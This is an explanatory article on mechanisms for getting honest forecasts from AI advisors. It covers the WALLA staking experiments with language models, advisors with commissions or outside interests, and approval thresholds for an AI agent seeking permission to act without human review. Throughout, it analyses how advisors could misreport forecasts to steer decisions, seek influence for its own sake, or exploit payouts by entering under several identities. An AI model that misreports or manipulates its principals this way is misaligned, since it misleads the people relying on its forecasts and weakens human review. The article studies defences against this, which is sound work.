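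Penalties help keep regret low. With penalties, the leading advisor can lose its lead only if the principal draws it, a one-in-n chance, whereas with prizes it can lose the lead whenever the principal draws another advisor. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues proposed a similar method that used prizes and showed that it was truthful, but they couldn't prove that its regret stayed low. On the football data, their method did worse than the weighted-score update, especially with many forecasters.

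Exact honesty also depends on belief independence, which means that an advisor must regard the outcome and its rivals' forecasts in one round as unrelated to those in any other round. An advisor can meet this condition while believing that a rival is very good or very bad, but not if it is unsure which and expects to find out.

Suppose advisor A believes the first delivery has a 0.7 chance of being on time and expects its only rival to report 0.9. A also thinks that if the delivery is late, the rival's model is faulty and will keep making bad forecasts, but that if it is on time, the rival's model is excellent and A has little hope of being followed again. A's first report then matters mainly if the delivery is late, so in the extreme case A should report close to 0.

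Belief independence is a strong assumption for AI advisors. A model that misjudges one supplier may well misjudge similar ones, and the principal tracks past accuracy because it expects accuracy to persist.

### When the principal hears only one advisor

Consulting every model in every round can be expensive. If the principal consults only one, it learns nothing about how the others would have done. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The table shows how fast regret grows with the best methods described here that keep advisors exactly honest, leaving out constant factors:

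| What advisors care about | Principal sees every forecast | Principal sees only the chosen advisor's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always honest) | √(T log n) | √(Tn) |
| The next round only | √(T log n) | √(Tn) |
| Any future rounds | √(Tn) × log T | T^(2/3) × n^(1/3) × log T |

Keeping myopic advisors honest therefore does not increase the rate at which regret grows. The same is true of forward-looking advisors if the principal sees every forecast and approximate honesty is enough, because regret under multiplicative weights grows no faster than √(T log n).

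Freeman and colleagues' original method for hearing one myopic advisor per round had higher regret. The principal usually picks an advisor according to the weights but sometimes picks one uniformly at random. It then divides the chosen advisor's squared error by that advisor's chance of being picked. Because an error by a rarely picked advisor can change the weights a lot, the principal has to keep the step size small so that no weight falls below zero. With three advisors and 10,000 forecasts, the method guarantees a regret of at most about 3,480, or 0.35 per forecast, which is too weak to be useful. On the football data, it did much better than the guarantee and only slightly worse than the standard algorithm, which isn't truthful.

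Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, show that in the worst case that method's regret grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3), whatever its settings. They improve it by slightly reducing the recorded error, more so for advisors the principal rarely consults. They also give a simpler method that avoids the division. The chosen advisor gives up weight in proportion to its error, and all the advisors share that weight according to the squares of their current weights. This cuts the guarantee in the same example to about 1,520.

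All these updates keep a myopic advisor honest because its new weight falls linearly as its own error rises, and its report can't change the slope.

For forward-looking advisors, Komiyama and colleagues split the rounds into two kinds. In a small share of rounds, about 7% with three advisors and 10,000 forecasts, the principal picks an advisor uniformly at random and records its error. In the other rounds, it follows the advisor with the fewest penalty points, which come only from the recorded errors. Advisors must not be able to tell which kind of round they are in, because an advisor that knew its forecast wouldn't count would have no reason to be honest.

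The principal can reduce regret by paying for one extra forecast per round from an advisor chosen at random. It uses this forecast only to check the advisor's accuracy. Regret then grows no faster than √(Tn) × log T, the same rate as when the principal sees every forecast.

### When the weights also decide the action

These guarantees no longer hold if the forecasts determine which supplier the principal uses. In the earlier case of the ignorant rival, for example, advisor A knows the true chances and advisor B reports 0.50 for both actions. They start with equal weights, and after each delivery the principal applies the weighted-score update with a step size of 0.5.

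If A is honest, the principal takes action 1, both advisors make the same error, and the weights don't change. If A understates action 1 by reporting 0.20, the principal takes action 2, the worse supplier. A's expected squared error is then 0.0625 lower than B's, so A gains influence, with its weight rising on average from 0.500 to 0.508.

Regret wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures only how well the principal forecasts the deliveries that take place. A principal that always used the second supplier and followed A's accurate forecast of 0.25 would have no regret, but only half as many of its deliveries would arrive on time.

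## Language models that set their own stakes

Under the weighted-score mechanism, an advisor that expects to beat the others does best to stake as much as it can, however small its advantage. If stakes also serve as weights, a small advantage counts as much as a large one. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed WALLA, a family of mechanisms that makes stakes more informative, and tested it on language models. Each model reports a forecast and a stake, and the principal averages the forecasts, weighting each by its stake. Suppose again that the principal has already chosen a supplier and only wants to know the chance of on-time delivery.

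### The payout formula

Advisor i's profit is

mᵢ × (sᵢ − bᵢ − c × mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the advisor's stake and sᵢ is its score under a strictly proper rule. The baseline bᵢ measures how well the other advisors did and depends only on their forecasts and stakes. The principal chooses the constant c, which sets the size of a penalty that grows with the square of the stake.

The advisor can't change the baseline, and its forecast doesn't affect the penalty. For any positive stake, even a foolish one, it therefore maximises its expected profit by maximising its own expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief. This holds whatever the other advisors do, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

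If an advisor expects an advantage of D over the baseline, its expected profit from a stake of m is mD − cm². The slope of this profit with respect to m is D − 2cm, so the profit is highest at m = D/(2c) if D is positive and at m = 0 otherwise. An advisor that expects twice the advantage stakes twice as much, and one that expects to do worse than the baseline stays out. An advisor that stakes D/(2c) expects a profit of D²/(4c), so it never expects to lose by taking part.

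In their experiments, Luo and colleagues set c to 1/2, which makes the best stake equal to the expected advantage. Their score for a yes-or-no question is 1 minus the squared error. If advisor A thinks the probability of yes is 0.8 and its only rival reports 0.5, A expects to score 0.84 and the rival to score 0.75, so A stakes the difference, 0.09. If the rival reports 0.7, A stakes only 0.01.

But the rival may be just as confident. If advisor B believes its own forecast of 0.5, it also expects an advantage of 0.09, because under the Brier score each advisor expects to win by the square of the gap between their forecasts. Both stake 0.09, so the combined forecast is 0.65, the simple average. With two advisors, the stakes can show which is better only if the advisors have some idea of how they compare, for instance from past results.

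### Why beliefs no longer have to be immutable

In their work on arbitrage, Chen and colleagues rewrite the weighted-score mechanism in a form that makes the difference from WALLA clear. If M is the total of all stakes, an advisor's profit in the older mechanism is

mᵢ × (M − mᵢ)/M × (sᵢ − the stake-weighted average of the other advisors' scores)

WALLA drops the fraction (M − mᵢ)/M, which comes from including the advisor's own score in the average. This fraction gave an advisor a reason to bias its forecast when the other advisors' stakes depended on what they knew.

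In the earlier example, A staked 10 and its best report fell from 0.5 to 0.23. WALLA would always multiply A's score by 10, so A would do best to report 0.5. If A saw the other stakes first and changed its belief, it would do best to report the new one. The tradeoff is that WALLA does not guarantee exact budget balance.

### What the principal can lose

Suppose A stakes 0.3, B stakes 0.1, and A's score is 0.5 higher than B's. Before penalties, A wins 0.15 and B loses 0.05, leaving a 0.10 gap for the principal to cover. The penalties bring in 0.05, so the principal pays the remaining 0.05.

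If scores lie between 0 and 1, the principal's loss can't exceed m − cm², where m is the largest single stake. This expression peaks at 1/(4c), when m is 1/(2c), so the loss can't exceed 1/(4c) however many advisors take part and however much they stake. The loss comes arbitrarily close to this limit when one advisor stakes 1/(2c) and scores 1, while its rivals stake almost nothing and score 0.

With c at 1/2, a principal that pays $1,000 times the formula can lose at most $500 on a forecast. Doubling c halves that maximum loss to $250, and also halves every advisor's best stake and expected profit. The advisors' shares of the weight stay the same, so the principal can set c to suit its budget without changing the combined forecast. But smaller profits give advisors less reason to pay for research.

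In practice the principal may profit. When four models staked on questions from two exam-style benchmarks, their average profits added up to −0.010 per question on the first and −0.020 on the second. On the same scale, the principal would have kept about $10 per question on the first and $20 on the second.

### Two ways to calculate the baseline

WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other advisors' scores as the baseline, while WALLA II uses the score of their stake-weighted average forecast. The choice of baseline matters when the other advisors disagree.

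In the earlier example of arbitrage, two rivals reported 0.2 and 0.8, and C, which knew nothing, reported 0.5 and beat their average score by 0.09 whatever happened. Under WALLA I, C can make a sure profit with any stake below 0.18. The penalty limits this sure profit to about $4 on the $1,000 scale, but C's stake also gives its uninformed forecast some weight. WALLA II instead compares C with the rivals' average forecast, which is also 0.5, so C has no advantage and would lose the penalty on anything it staked.

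Closing this loophole means that an advisor can sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves, as in the older no-arbitrage mechanism. Under the Brier score, WALLA II never pays more than WALLA I for the same reports, so the same limit applies to the principal's loss.

Under either version, an advisor can gain by entering under several names, which Lambert and colleagues had required their mechanism to prevent. Luo and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula, because two small stakes incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Suppose an advisor expects an advantage of 0.09 over rivals that stake 0.9 in total. Under WALLA I, it would stake 0.09 and expect to earn $4.05. With two identities, it would stake about 0.077 under each and expect $6.84 in total, and its combined stake would rise by 70%. A firm that can run many copies of a model could easily gain weight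 in the decision this way.

A firm could also use one identity to raise the payment to another. If nobody else staked anything, a firm that believed the probability was 0.5 could report 0.5 under one name and 1 under another, with only a token stake on the second. The bad forecast would lower the baseline for the good one, and the firm would expect to take about $31 from the principal without having any useful information.

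### How the models learned to stake

The experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B and Llama3.1-8B are general models, while Llama3-Aloe-8B and BioMistral-7B specialise in medicine. Luo and colleagues left all four unchanged and took each forecast from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They trained only a small "wager network" for each model, which takes the model's hidden state (the internal numbers computed after reading the question) as input and outputs a stake.

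Each network can learn from its own payouts alone, without access to another model's forecast, stake or hidden state. Dividing the payout by the stake and adding c times the stake gives the model's actual advantage. If c is 0.5 and a model stakes 0.2 and receives 0.03, its advantage was 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. All the networks trained at the same time, so each had to adjust while the others were changing.

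The training target differs slightly from the theory. It is the stake that would have been best for each question in hindsight, which is zero if the model did worse than the baseline. A network trained on squared error learns the average of these targets. Suppose a delivery has a true chance of 0.5 of being on time, an informed rival reports 0.5, and an uninformed model reports 0.9. The uninformed model scores 0.24 more than the rival if the delivery is on time and 0.56 less if it is late. Its expected advantage is −0.16, so it should stake nothing. But its targets are 0.24 and 0, so the network learns to stake 0.12.

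This may help explain why all four models lost money on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although each could have avoided losses by staking nothing. The losses for Gemma-2 and Llama3.1 were within the margin of error. Overconfident forecasts are another possible cause. When Luo and colleagues corrected only Gemma-2's overconfidence, its average loss on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by about half. A firm paid under WALLA would therefore have a reason to improve its model's calibration.

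### Results with different models

The strongest comparison was with stacked generalisation, in which one central network reads the hidden states of all the models and sets their weights. Independent firms might refuse to share that information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when all four models took part:

| Questions | Best single model | Uniform average | WALLA I | Central network |
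|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, one model sees the relevant abstract | – | 76.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 |
| PubMedQA, another also sees an irrelevant abstract | – | 74.6 | 81.2 | 84.4 |

WALLA beat the uniform average every time and came within three or four points of the central network. But on the general-knowledge and science questions, a principal would have done slightly better by always using Gemma-2. The science result is still encouraging, because the wager networks had trained only on MMLU.

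With just two models, Llama3.1 and Aloe, WALLA gained less than 0.3 points over the uniform average on each of the first three sets. Weights can't help much when there are only two advisors of similar ability.

Luo and colleagues also adjusted every model's forecasts to improve its calibration. This raised WALLA's accuracy on the last two rows to 86.2% and 87.2%, above the central network's. The comparison favors WALLA, because the central network used the unadjusted forecasts.

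### Pools of 4, 8 and 12 copies

Another set of experiments used identical copies of one model and, for each question, gave useful evidence to one randomly chosen copy. Each copy's wager network therefore had to detect when that copy had the evidence.

On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, the informed copy saw the abstract of the relevant paper. With four copies, WALLA I answered 87.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.7% for the uniform average and 87.8% for the central network. With eight copies, WALLA I scored 87.1%, while the uniform average fell to 67.2%.

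The other dataset, BayesX, consists of 10,000 artificial forecasting problems. The chance of an event starts at 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence can move the right answer towards 0.5, so the informed copy tends to give less confident forecasts than the others. A method that weights models by confidence ranked the informed copy last every time and did worse than the uniform average. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest weight.

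Even so, WALLA fell behind the central network as the pool grew:

| Method | PubMedQA, 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies | BayesX, 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 0.208 | 0.254 | 0.273 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| WALLA I | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.121 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| WALLA II | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 8.7 | 16.1 | 24.6 |
| Central network | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

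The PubMedQA figures measure how much the combined forecast's squared error, summed over both answers, exceeded that of the best copy on each question. The BayesX figures measure the average distance from the right probability in percentage points. Lower is better for both.

With 12 copies on BayesX, WALLA's forecasts were off by 24 points on average, three times the central network's average error. The informed copy alone would have been off by about 10. Since it always had the largest weight, the other 11 copies must have staked small amounts that added up. Their average errors suggest that together they held about half of the weight. The training target described above could cause these small stakes, but Luo and colleagues didn't test the cause. A principal could try ignoring stakes below a threshold, but advisors would then have a reason to raise small stakes above it.

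These experiments test whether models can learn useful stakes. The forecasts came from frozen models that had no opportunity to misreport, so the experiments don't test honesty, and the case for it rests on the proof.

The forecasts also weren't used to choose an action, and every question had a fixed answer whatever the models reported. If the principal used the forecasts to choose between suppliers, as in the case of the ignorant rival, WALLA would pay the informed advisor to steer the principal towards the worse supplier, as the zero-sum score does.

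### What if a model values weight for its own sake?

Luo and colleagues assume that an advisor cares only about its payout. The following derivation, which isn't in their paper, extends their formula to advisors that also value weight.

Suppose an advisor values each unit of its stake m at g, in addition to any payout. It now maximises m(D + g) − cm², so its best stake is (D + g)/(2c) if D + g is positive. An advisor that would have taken part anyway raises its stake by g/(2c). One that expects to do worse than the others also takes part if its expected disadvantage is smaller than g. The advisor still reports its forecast honestly, because the extra term doesn't depend on the forecast.

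For example, take the earlier supplier that is equally likely to be reliable (a 0.75 chance of on-time delivery) or unreliable (0.25). A has found out that it is reliable. B hasn't done the research and reports 0.50. A expects an advantage of 0.0625 and B expects a disadvantage of the same size. With c at 1/2, the results are:

| Value of each unit of stake, g | A's stake | B's stake | B's share of the weight | Combined forecast |
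|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0% | 0.750 |
| 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 44% | 0.641 |

(In the first row, B must stake a tiny amount because A's baseline is undefined if nobody else stakes anything.) As g rises, the advisors' real differences matter less and the result approaches a simple average. The result is worse if only B values weight. With g at 0.5 for B and zero for A, B gets 87.5% of the weight and the combined forecast is 0.531, even though both forecasts are honest.

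On the $1,000 scale, B expects to lose about $123 for this influence, which it values at about $219. A principal might look for advisors that keep staking heavily and losing money, though losses alone would be weak evidence that an advisor values influence. The MMLU results show that models can lose money on average even when their training gives them no reward for weight.

An advisor is more likely to value its share of the weight than its stake as such. Raising the penalty doesn't solve this problem, because all the stakes shrink together and a given share becomes cheaper to buy. Suppose the principal pays K times the formula, and an advisor would value having all the weight at V. If u is c times the advisor's stake and U is the total of these amounts over all advisors, the advisor maximises

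(K/c) × (uD − u²) + V × u/U

The shares therefore depend on V only through the ratio of V to K/c, where K/c is four times the principal's maximum loss. The principal has to accept a larger maximum loss to weaken the incentive to seek influence.

Even a modest preference for influence matters, because ordinary payouts are far below the principal's maximum loss. If that maximum is $500 and both advisors in the example value full weight at $50, B ends up with 36% of the weight. If they value it at $5, B still gets 6%.

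## Advisors that care which decision is made

So far, an advisor has had reason to favor an action only because it would raise the advisor's score or weight. An advisor may also have reasons other than the principal's rewards. For example, the firm that runs it may earn a commission from one of the suppliers, or training may have given the model a preference. An advisor's outside interest in an action is the action's value to it apart from its reward.

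Zero-sum scores remove an advisor's motive to steer toward decisions whose outcomes are easier to predict, but they don't remove any outside interest it has in which decision is made. They can only lower the advisor's score for steering, and how much they lower it depends heavily on the decision rule.

### What steering costs against an honest rival

Suppose the second supplier pays advisor A's owner a commission if the principal takes action 2. Advisor B has no such interest and honestly reports 0.50 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2. The principal pays each advisor $1,000 times its zero-sum log score.

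Under mean-max, A can report 0 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 2. The averages are then 0.250 and 0.255, so the principal takes action 2 and never tests the forecast of 0. A's forecast for action 2 is off by one percentage point, which lowers its expected score by about 0.0003, or 26 cents. A higher multiplier hardly helps, because A can report a number closer to the truth, such as 0.251, which would cost it less than a cent at the current multiplier.

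A does need to predict B's report accurately. If B had reported 0.52 for action 1, the principal would have taken that action, and A would have scored minus infinity if delivery had been on time. Reporting 0.01 and 0.27 is safer. It costs A about $1 if the plan works and about $1,614 on average if it fails.

Under optimistic-max, A cannot lower B's honest forecast of 0.50 for action 1, so A has to promote action 2 by reporting at least 0.50 for it. The principal will then test that forecast. The expected cost is 0.131, or $131.

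| Decision rule | A's report for action 1 | A's report for action 2 | Chance of action 2 | Expected cost to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | 0 | 0.26 | 100% | $0.26 |
| Random-max | Just under 0.375 | 0.375 | 50% | $34 |
| Optimistic-max | 0.50 | Just over 0.50 | 100% | $131 |

Additional honest rivals make it more expensive for A to change the decision under mean-max, but not under optimistic-max. With two of them, A has to report more than 0.50 for action 2 under mean-max, which costs $131. With three, it has to report more than 0.75, which costs $549, and with four it can't change the decision at all. Under optimistic-max the cost stays at $131 however many honest rivals there are, because a single favourable forecast is enough to change the decision.

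The cost also depends on how much worse the promoted action is. Under the Brier score and optimistic-max, promoting an action whose chance of success is lower by d costs A $1,000 × d². A $50 commission would cover the cost of promoting a supplier that is up to 22 percentage points less likely to deliver on time. If on-time delivery is worth $100,000, the principal could lose about $22,000. Keeping that loss below $1,000 would require raising the multiplier from $1,000 to $500,000.

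### Deducting the interest from the reward

A principal who knows an advisor's outside interest can cancel it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is 0.4 or higher and pays the forecaster $1,000 × (1 − squared error), and the forecaster also receives a $200 kickback for a booking. A forecaster who believes 0.3 expects $790 from an honest report. Reporting 0.4 lowers the expected fee to $780 but adds the kickback, for a total of $980. If the mayor deducts $200 from the fee whenever she books the hall, the forecaster expects only $780 from reporting 0.4, which is $10 less than from an honest report.

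Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule and proves that honesty is a best report only under rules of this form:

payment = proper score − the advisor's interest in the action taken

If the advisor's interest depends on the outcome, the principal deducts the amount for the outcome that occurred. The principal can use any proper score, even one unrelated to the advisor's interests.

In this model the mayor sees the weather whichever venue she picks. A principal choosing between suppliers sees only the chosen one deliver, so it needs both the deduction and a scheme for handling untested forecasts about the other. With zero-sum scores, deducting A's commission whenever the principal takes action 2 leaves A with only its zero-sum score, so Hudson's theorem applies again. The fee now varies with the action, but only to cancel the advisor's existing incentive to steer the decision.

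The deduction may make the advisor unwilling to take part. If the mayor paid only $100 × (1 − squared error), a forecaster who believed 0.5 would earn $75 on average and then lose $200. Even a forecaster who expects a positive fee might stay silent in the hope that the mayor will book the hall anyway. The cheapest rule that removes this reason for silence pays $200 if the mayor chooses the park and nothing if she chooses the hall. The forecaster then receives $200 in either case and has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be accurate, so the mayor would have to add a small strictly proper score.

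In general, the principal may have to pay an advisor as much as the largest difference between what any two actions are worth to that advisor. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisors whose interests match the principal's, or who have little at stake compared with the principal.

The principal doesn't have to reveal how it will decide. It can announce the score and promise to deduct the advisor's interest in whichever action it takes. But it has to know that interest, and it may not be able to find out by asking. Boutilier mentions preliminary results suggesting that a principal that always takes the best action can't generally get an advisor to report both its forecast and its interests honestly.

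The mayor can limit the damage even if she knows only roughly what each venue is worth to the forecaster. Suppose she knows each value to within a range of $10 and deducts the midpoint. A lie can then gain the forecaster at most $10. A lie of size d costs it $1,000 × d², so its report will be within 0.1 of its belief. Such a lie can change the mayor's decision only if the belief is within 0.1 of her threshold, where she is close to indifferent. She could reduce the harm further with a score that penalises errors most heavily near the threshold.

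In the supplier example, a $10 mistake about A's commission would be harmless under optimistic-max, because steering costs $131. Under mean-max with one honest rival, steering costs so little that almost any uncorrected interest would make it worthwhile.

Compensation also becomes expensive with many experts. In a market scoring rule, a trader with an outside interest may prefer not to change the current forecast because it already leads to the action the trader wants. Boutilier finds that the principal has to pay such traders to take part, and that this payment, unlike the market's ordinary subsidy, apparently has to grow in proportion to their number even when they all want the same thing.

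### When the principal doesn't know the interests

*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) studies several advisors whose interests are private. In its main example, a city decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of its experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that the barriers would make less valuable.

Suppose the city spends $10 million times the average forecast of four experts and pays each of them $1,000 × (1 − squared error). One expert also gains a cent for every $100 the city spends. If it raises its forecast by d above its honest estimate, spending rises by $2.5 million × d, which earns the expert $250 × d, but its expected payment for accuracy falls by $1,000 × d². It earns the most by exaggerating by 0.125. The city then spends an extra $312,500, and the expert ends up only about $16 better off.

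An advisor always gains from some exaggeration here, because a very small lie barely reduces its expected payment under a smooth proper score, while the lie's effect on spending is proportional to its size. Wüthrich and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever payments and decision rule the principal uses, a finite budget can't guarantee the decision the principal would have made from honest forecasts, unless that decision ignores the forecasts altogether.

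For small interests, the unavoidable distortion is proportional to the advisors' total outside interest and inversely proportional to the principal's budget. Having more advisors also reduces the distortion. If the city divided the same $4,000 among eight experts, the one with the interest would add only $156,250 to spending. Wüthrich and colleagues design a payment rule that rewards accuracy most where the decision responds most to the forecasts. For a family of decision rules made up of straight-line segments, this payment rule keeps the distortion close to the smallest possible.

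The result is worse for decisions that jump. If the city spent either nothing or the full $10 million, depending on a threshold, then for some beliefs the decision would be off by at least $625,000, one sixteenth of the jump, no matter how large the budget. A choice between two suppliers also involves a jump. This result is compatible with Boutilier's more reassuring bound, which measures the principal's loss rather than the error in the decision. Close to the threshold, even a small lie can reverse the decision, but the principal loses little from the reversal if they were nearly indifferent.

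Outside bribes are easier to deal with than the advisors' own interests. Suppose a construction company promises an expert a share of whatever the city spends. The company has to pay that share on all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway. A larger budget for accuracy payments reduces the extra spending that the bribe produces. Wüthrich and colleagues show that beyond some finite budget, the company does better not to bribe anyone.

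### Raising the bar for approval

The principal can predict how much an advisor will exaggerate and allow for it, instead of trying to make the advisor honest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies this approach to an AI agent that asks permission to act without human review. The agent reports its chance of success. A strictly proper score rewards it for accuracy, but it also values approval.

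Suppose a successful action earns the principal $100,000, a failed one costs it $150,000, and refusing permission earns and costs nothing. The principal breaks even when the chance of success is 0.6, so it wants to approve only actions with a higher chance than that. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the scale of the Brier score. This number is the prize-to-accuracy ratio, the value of approval divided by the weight the agent puts on its score.

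If the principal approves every report of 0.6 or more, an agent with a true chance of 0.4 can report 0.6 and lose only (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04 in expected score, which equals the value of approval to the agent. The principal would therefore approve everything above 0.4, including actions on which it expects to lose almost $50,000. To prevent this, the principal can raise the threshold until an agent at the break-even point of 0.6 is only just willing to report it. Under the Brier score, that threshold is 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

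| True chance | Cost of reporting 0.80 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.0400 | 0.60 or 0.80 | Either; the principal is indifferent |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.90 | – | 0.90 | Yes |

The principal approves exactly the actions it would approve if it knew the true chances, even though every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerates. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable threshold exists for every strictly proper score, provided the prize isn't too large. With the same numbers, the threshold for the log score is about 0.731. The threshold doesn't depend on how common good and bad actions are.

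They also prove that these tools can't give the principal both perfect approvals and honest reports. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, agents paid by the Brier score would all exaggerate by the same amount, except near the ends of the scale, and the principal could subtract it. But a linear rule can't separate good actions from bad ones, since it gives both some chance of approval. Any rule that does separate them rewards some agents for misreporting. Such a rule doesn't need a sudden cutoff. In the example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, but no more gradually.

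Under the Brier score, an agent at the break-even probability of 0.6 loses (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 in expectation by reporting 1. If approval is worth more than that to the agent, some agents below break-even are also willing to report 1, and no approval threshold can screen them out. The principal can then approve reports of 1 only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.32, a 50% chance of approval again attracts only agents above 0.6, but the principal gives up half the good actions. The log score avoids this limit because a false report of certainty risks an infinite penalty.

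The principal has to know the ratio to set the bar correctly. If it sets the bar at 0.8 but approval is really worth 0.09, it will approve every agent whose estimated chance of success is above 0.5. If approval is worth only 0.01, it will refuse good actions whose chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.7. The model also covers only one agent and one decision, and it assumes that every report is scored, even when the principal refuses permission. A principal that sees outcomes only for the actions it approves would need another way to check reports on the actions it refuses.

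Lovén and Tarkoma discuss the case of several agents only briefly. With many reports, a cluster at exactly 0.8 would show that some agents were exaggerating, but detection alone doesn't change which report earns an agent the most reward. Charging the agent for approval, as Boutilier's rule would, makes its reports honest again but doesn't improve the approvals. An AI agent may have no means to pay the charge, especially if someone else set its training reward.

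The raised bar therefore suits a principal that uses the forecast only for one yes-or-no decision. It doesn't suit a principal that wants to compare or average several advisors' forecasts, because advisors whose actual beliefs are 0.65 and 0.79 would both report 0.80.

### Wagers among people who also vote

Sometimes the advisors are also the decision-makers. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) considers a group whose members prefer some projects to others and have information about how each project would affect outsiders, for example through carbon emissions. A member could give a false forecast to help its favourite project, or vote for a project because it expects to earn more from its forecast about that project.

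Their solution begins with a decision wagering mechanism. Every member forecasts the effect of every project. The group then picks one project, observes its effect and cancels the wagers on the others. If the chosen project had probability p of being picked and all members stake the same amount, each member receives

(1/p) × (own score − average score of all members)

These payments add up to zero whichever project the group picks, so the wagering needs no subsidy. Dividing by p, as in Chen and colleagues' decision markets, removes any reason to favour a project just because a forecast about it will pay well.

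The vote sets each project's probability of being chosen. Members buy votes for or against projects at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, and the mechanism adds votes on behalf of outsiders based on the forecasts. A project's probability is proportional to e raised to its vote total, so every project has some chance of being chosen.

A member can still misreport its forecast to influence those extra votes. The wagers limit how far it will go, because it won't give up more in expected payments than the decision is worth to it. Suppose that four members forecast on-time delivery at $1,000 times the Brier score, and one of them gains $50 if the group takes action 2. Shifting its forecast for either supplier away from its true belief costs that member an expected $750 times the square of the shift, so it won't shift the forecast by more than 0.26. Reducing this limit to 0.05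 would mean raising the $1,000 multiplier to about $26,700. If the group then chose a supplier it had only a 5% chance of choosing, a member whose forecast was completely wrong could owe the others $400,000.

For a choice between two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that any equilibrium achieves at least this share of the best possible total welfare:

1 − 2√ε/T − (4/T)^(2/5)

T is the total welfare from the best project divided by the largest value that any one member puts on a project. A smaller ε means larger wagers. With ε at 1, the guarantee is about 70% when T is 100, 89% when T is 1,000, and zero when T is 5. The scheme therefore suits a large group of members with small interests better than a principal with three advisors, one of which has a large stake in the choice.

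It also has the weaknesses of its parts. The wagering analysis assumes that participants' beliefs do not change, and the group must sometimes carry out a project it thinks is worse.

### Opposed interests that cancel out

All these schemes try to offset or outweigh an advisor's outside interest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on advisors having different interests, and uses no scores or payments. A user talks to several AI models and then chooses an action. Each model's provider wants to influence that choice. In one example, a doctor consults models that all aim to help patients recover, but each also favours a particular company's drugs.

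They require that some mixture of the advisors' utilities is close to the user's own. If U₁ to Uₖ are the advisors' utilities and u is the user's, there must be non-negative weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and outcome. No single advisor has to be close to the user, and the user doesn't have to know the weights.

Suppose on-time delivery is worth 0.6 to the user and to both advisors. Advisor A also gains 0.2 if the user takes action 1, and advisor B gains 0.2 if the user takes action 2. The average of the advisors' utilities is then the user's utility plus 0.1, whichever action the user takes, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

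Now suppose that only the advisors know whether the first supplier's chance of delivering on time is 0.5 or zero. The user thinks zero is more likely and would take action 2 without advice. In either case, one of the advisors has a reason to correct a mistake. If the chance is 0.5, A gains by revealing it, because its expected utility rises from 0.15 to 0.50. If the chance is zero, A would still like the user to take action 1, but B gains by revealing the truth, because its expected utility is 0.35 under action 2 and zero under action 1.

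The theorem generalises this argument. It assumes that a perfectly aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action.

1. In an equilibrium, no advisor gains by switching to the advice a perfectly aligned one would give.
2. The user would make the same choice whichever advisor switched, because what matters is the information and not who provides it.
3. The weighted average of the advisors' utilities therefore can't rise after such a switch. That average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from the constant, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off in the equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned advisor.

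The guarantee weakens when the advisors share an interest. If A and B both gained 0.2 from action 2, the smallest possible ε would be 0.1. Suppose the first supplier's chance is 0.5. If both advisors conceal this, the user takes action 2 and each advisor expects 0.35. Revealing it would give each 0.30, so neither has a reason to reveal it. The user loses 0.15, within the theorem's bound of 0.2.

The assumptions are strong even when the interests differ. All the advisors have the same information, as in Hudson's theorem. Each provider commits in advance to how its model will respond, and the user knows these commitments and draws the right conclusions from them. The proof covers only one advisor switching at a time, so it doesn't apply to advisors that coordinate.

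Collina and colleagues relax some of this in two further versions. In the first, the user reports its beliefs honestly during the conversation and then chooses partly at random, with the probability of each action proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). A perfectly aligned advisor then only needs to give the user good estimates of each action's utility. With two actions and λ at 20, the randomness lowers the user's expected utility by at most 0.035. But the guarantee weakens by up to e^(4λη) − 1, where η is the largest error in those estimates. This is about 0.08 if η is 0.001, but if η is 0.01 it exceeds the whole range of possible utilities, so the guarantee is empty.

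In the second version, the user tests all the models and relies only on the one that gives the best results on average. Providers compete to be chosen, and the near-optimal guarantee holds without any assumption about how the information is distributed. The user still needs to measure each model's value accurately.

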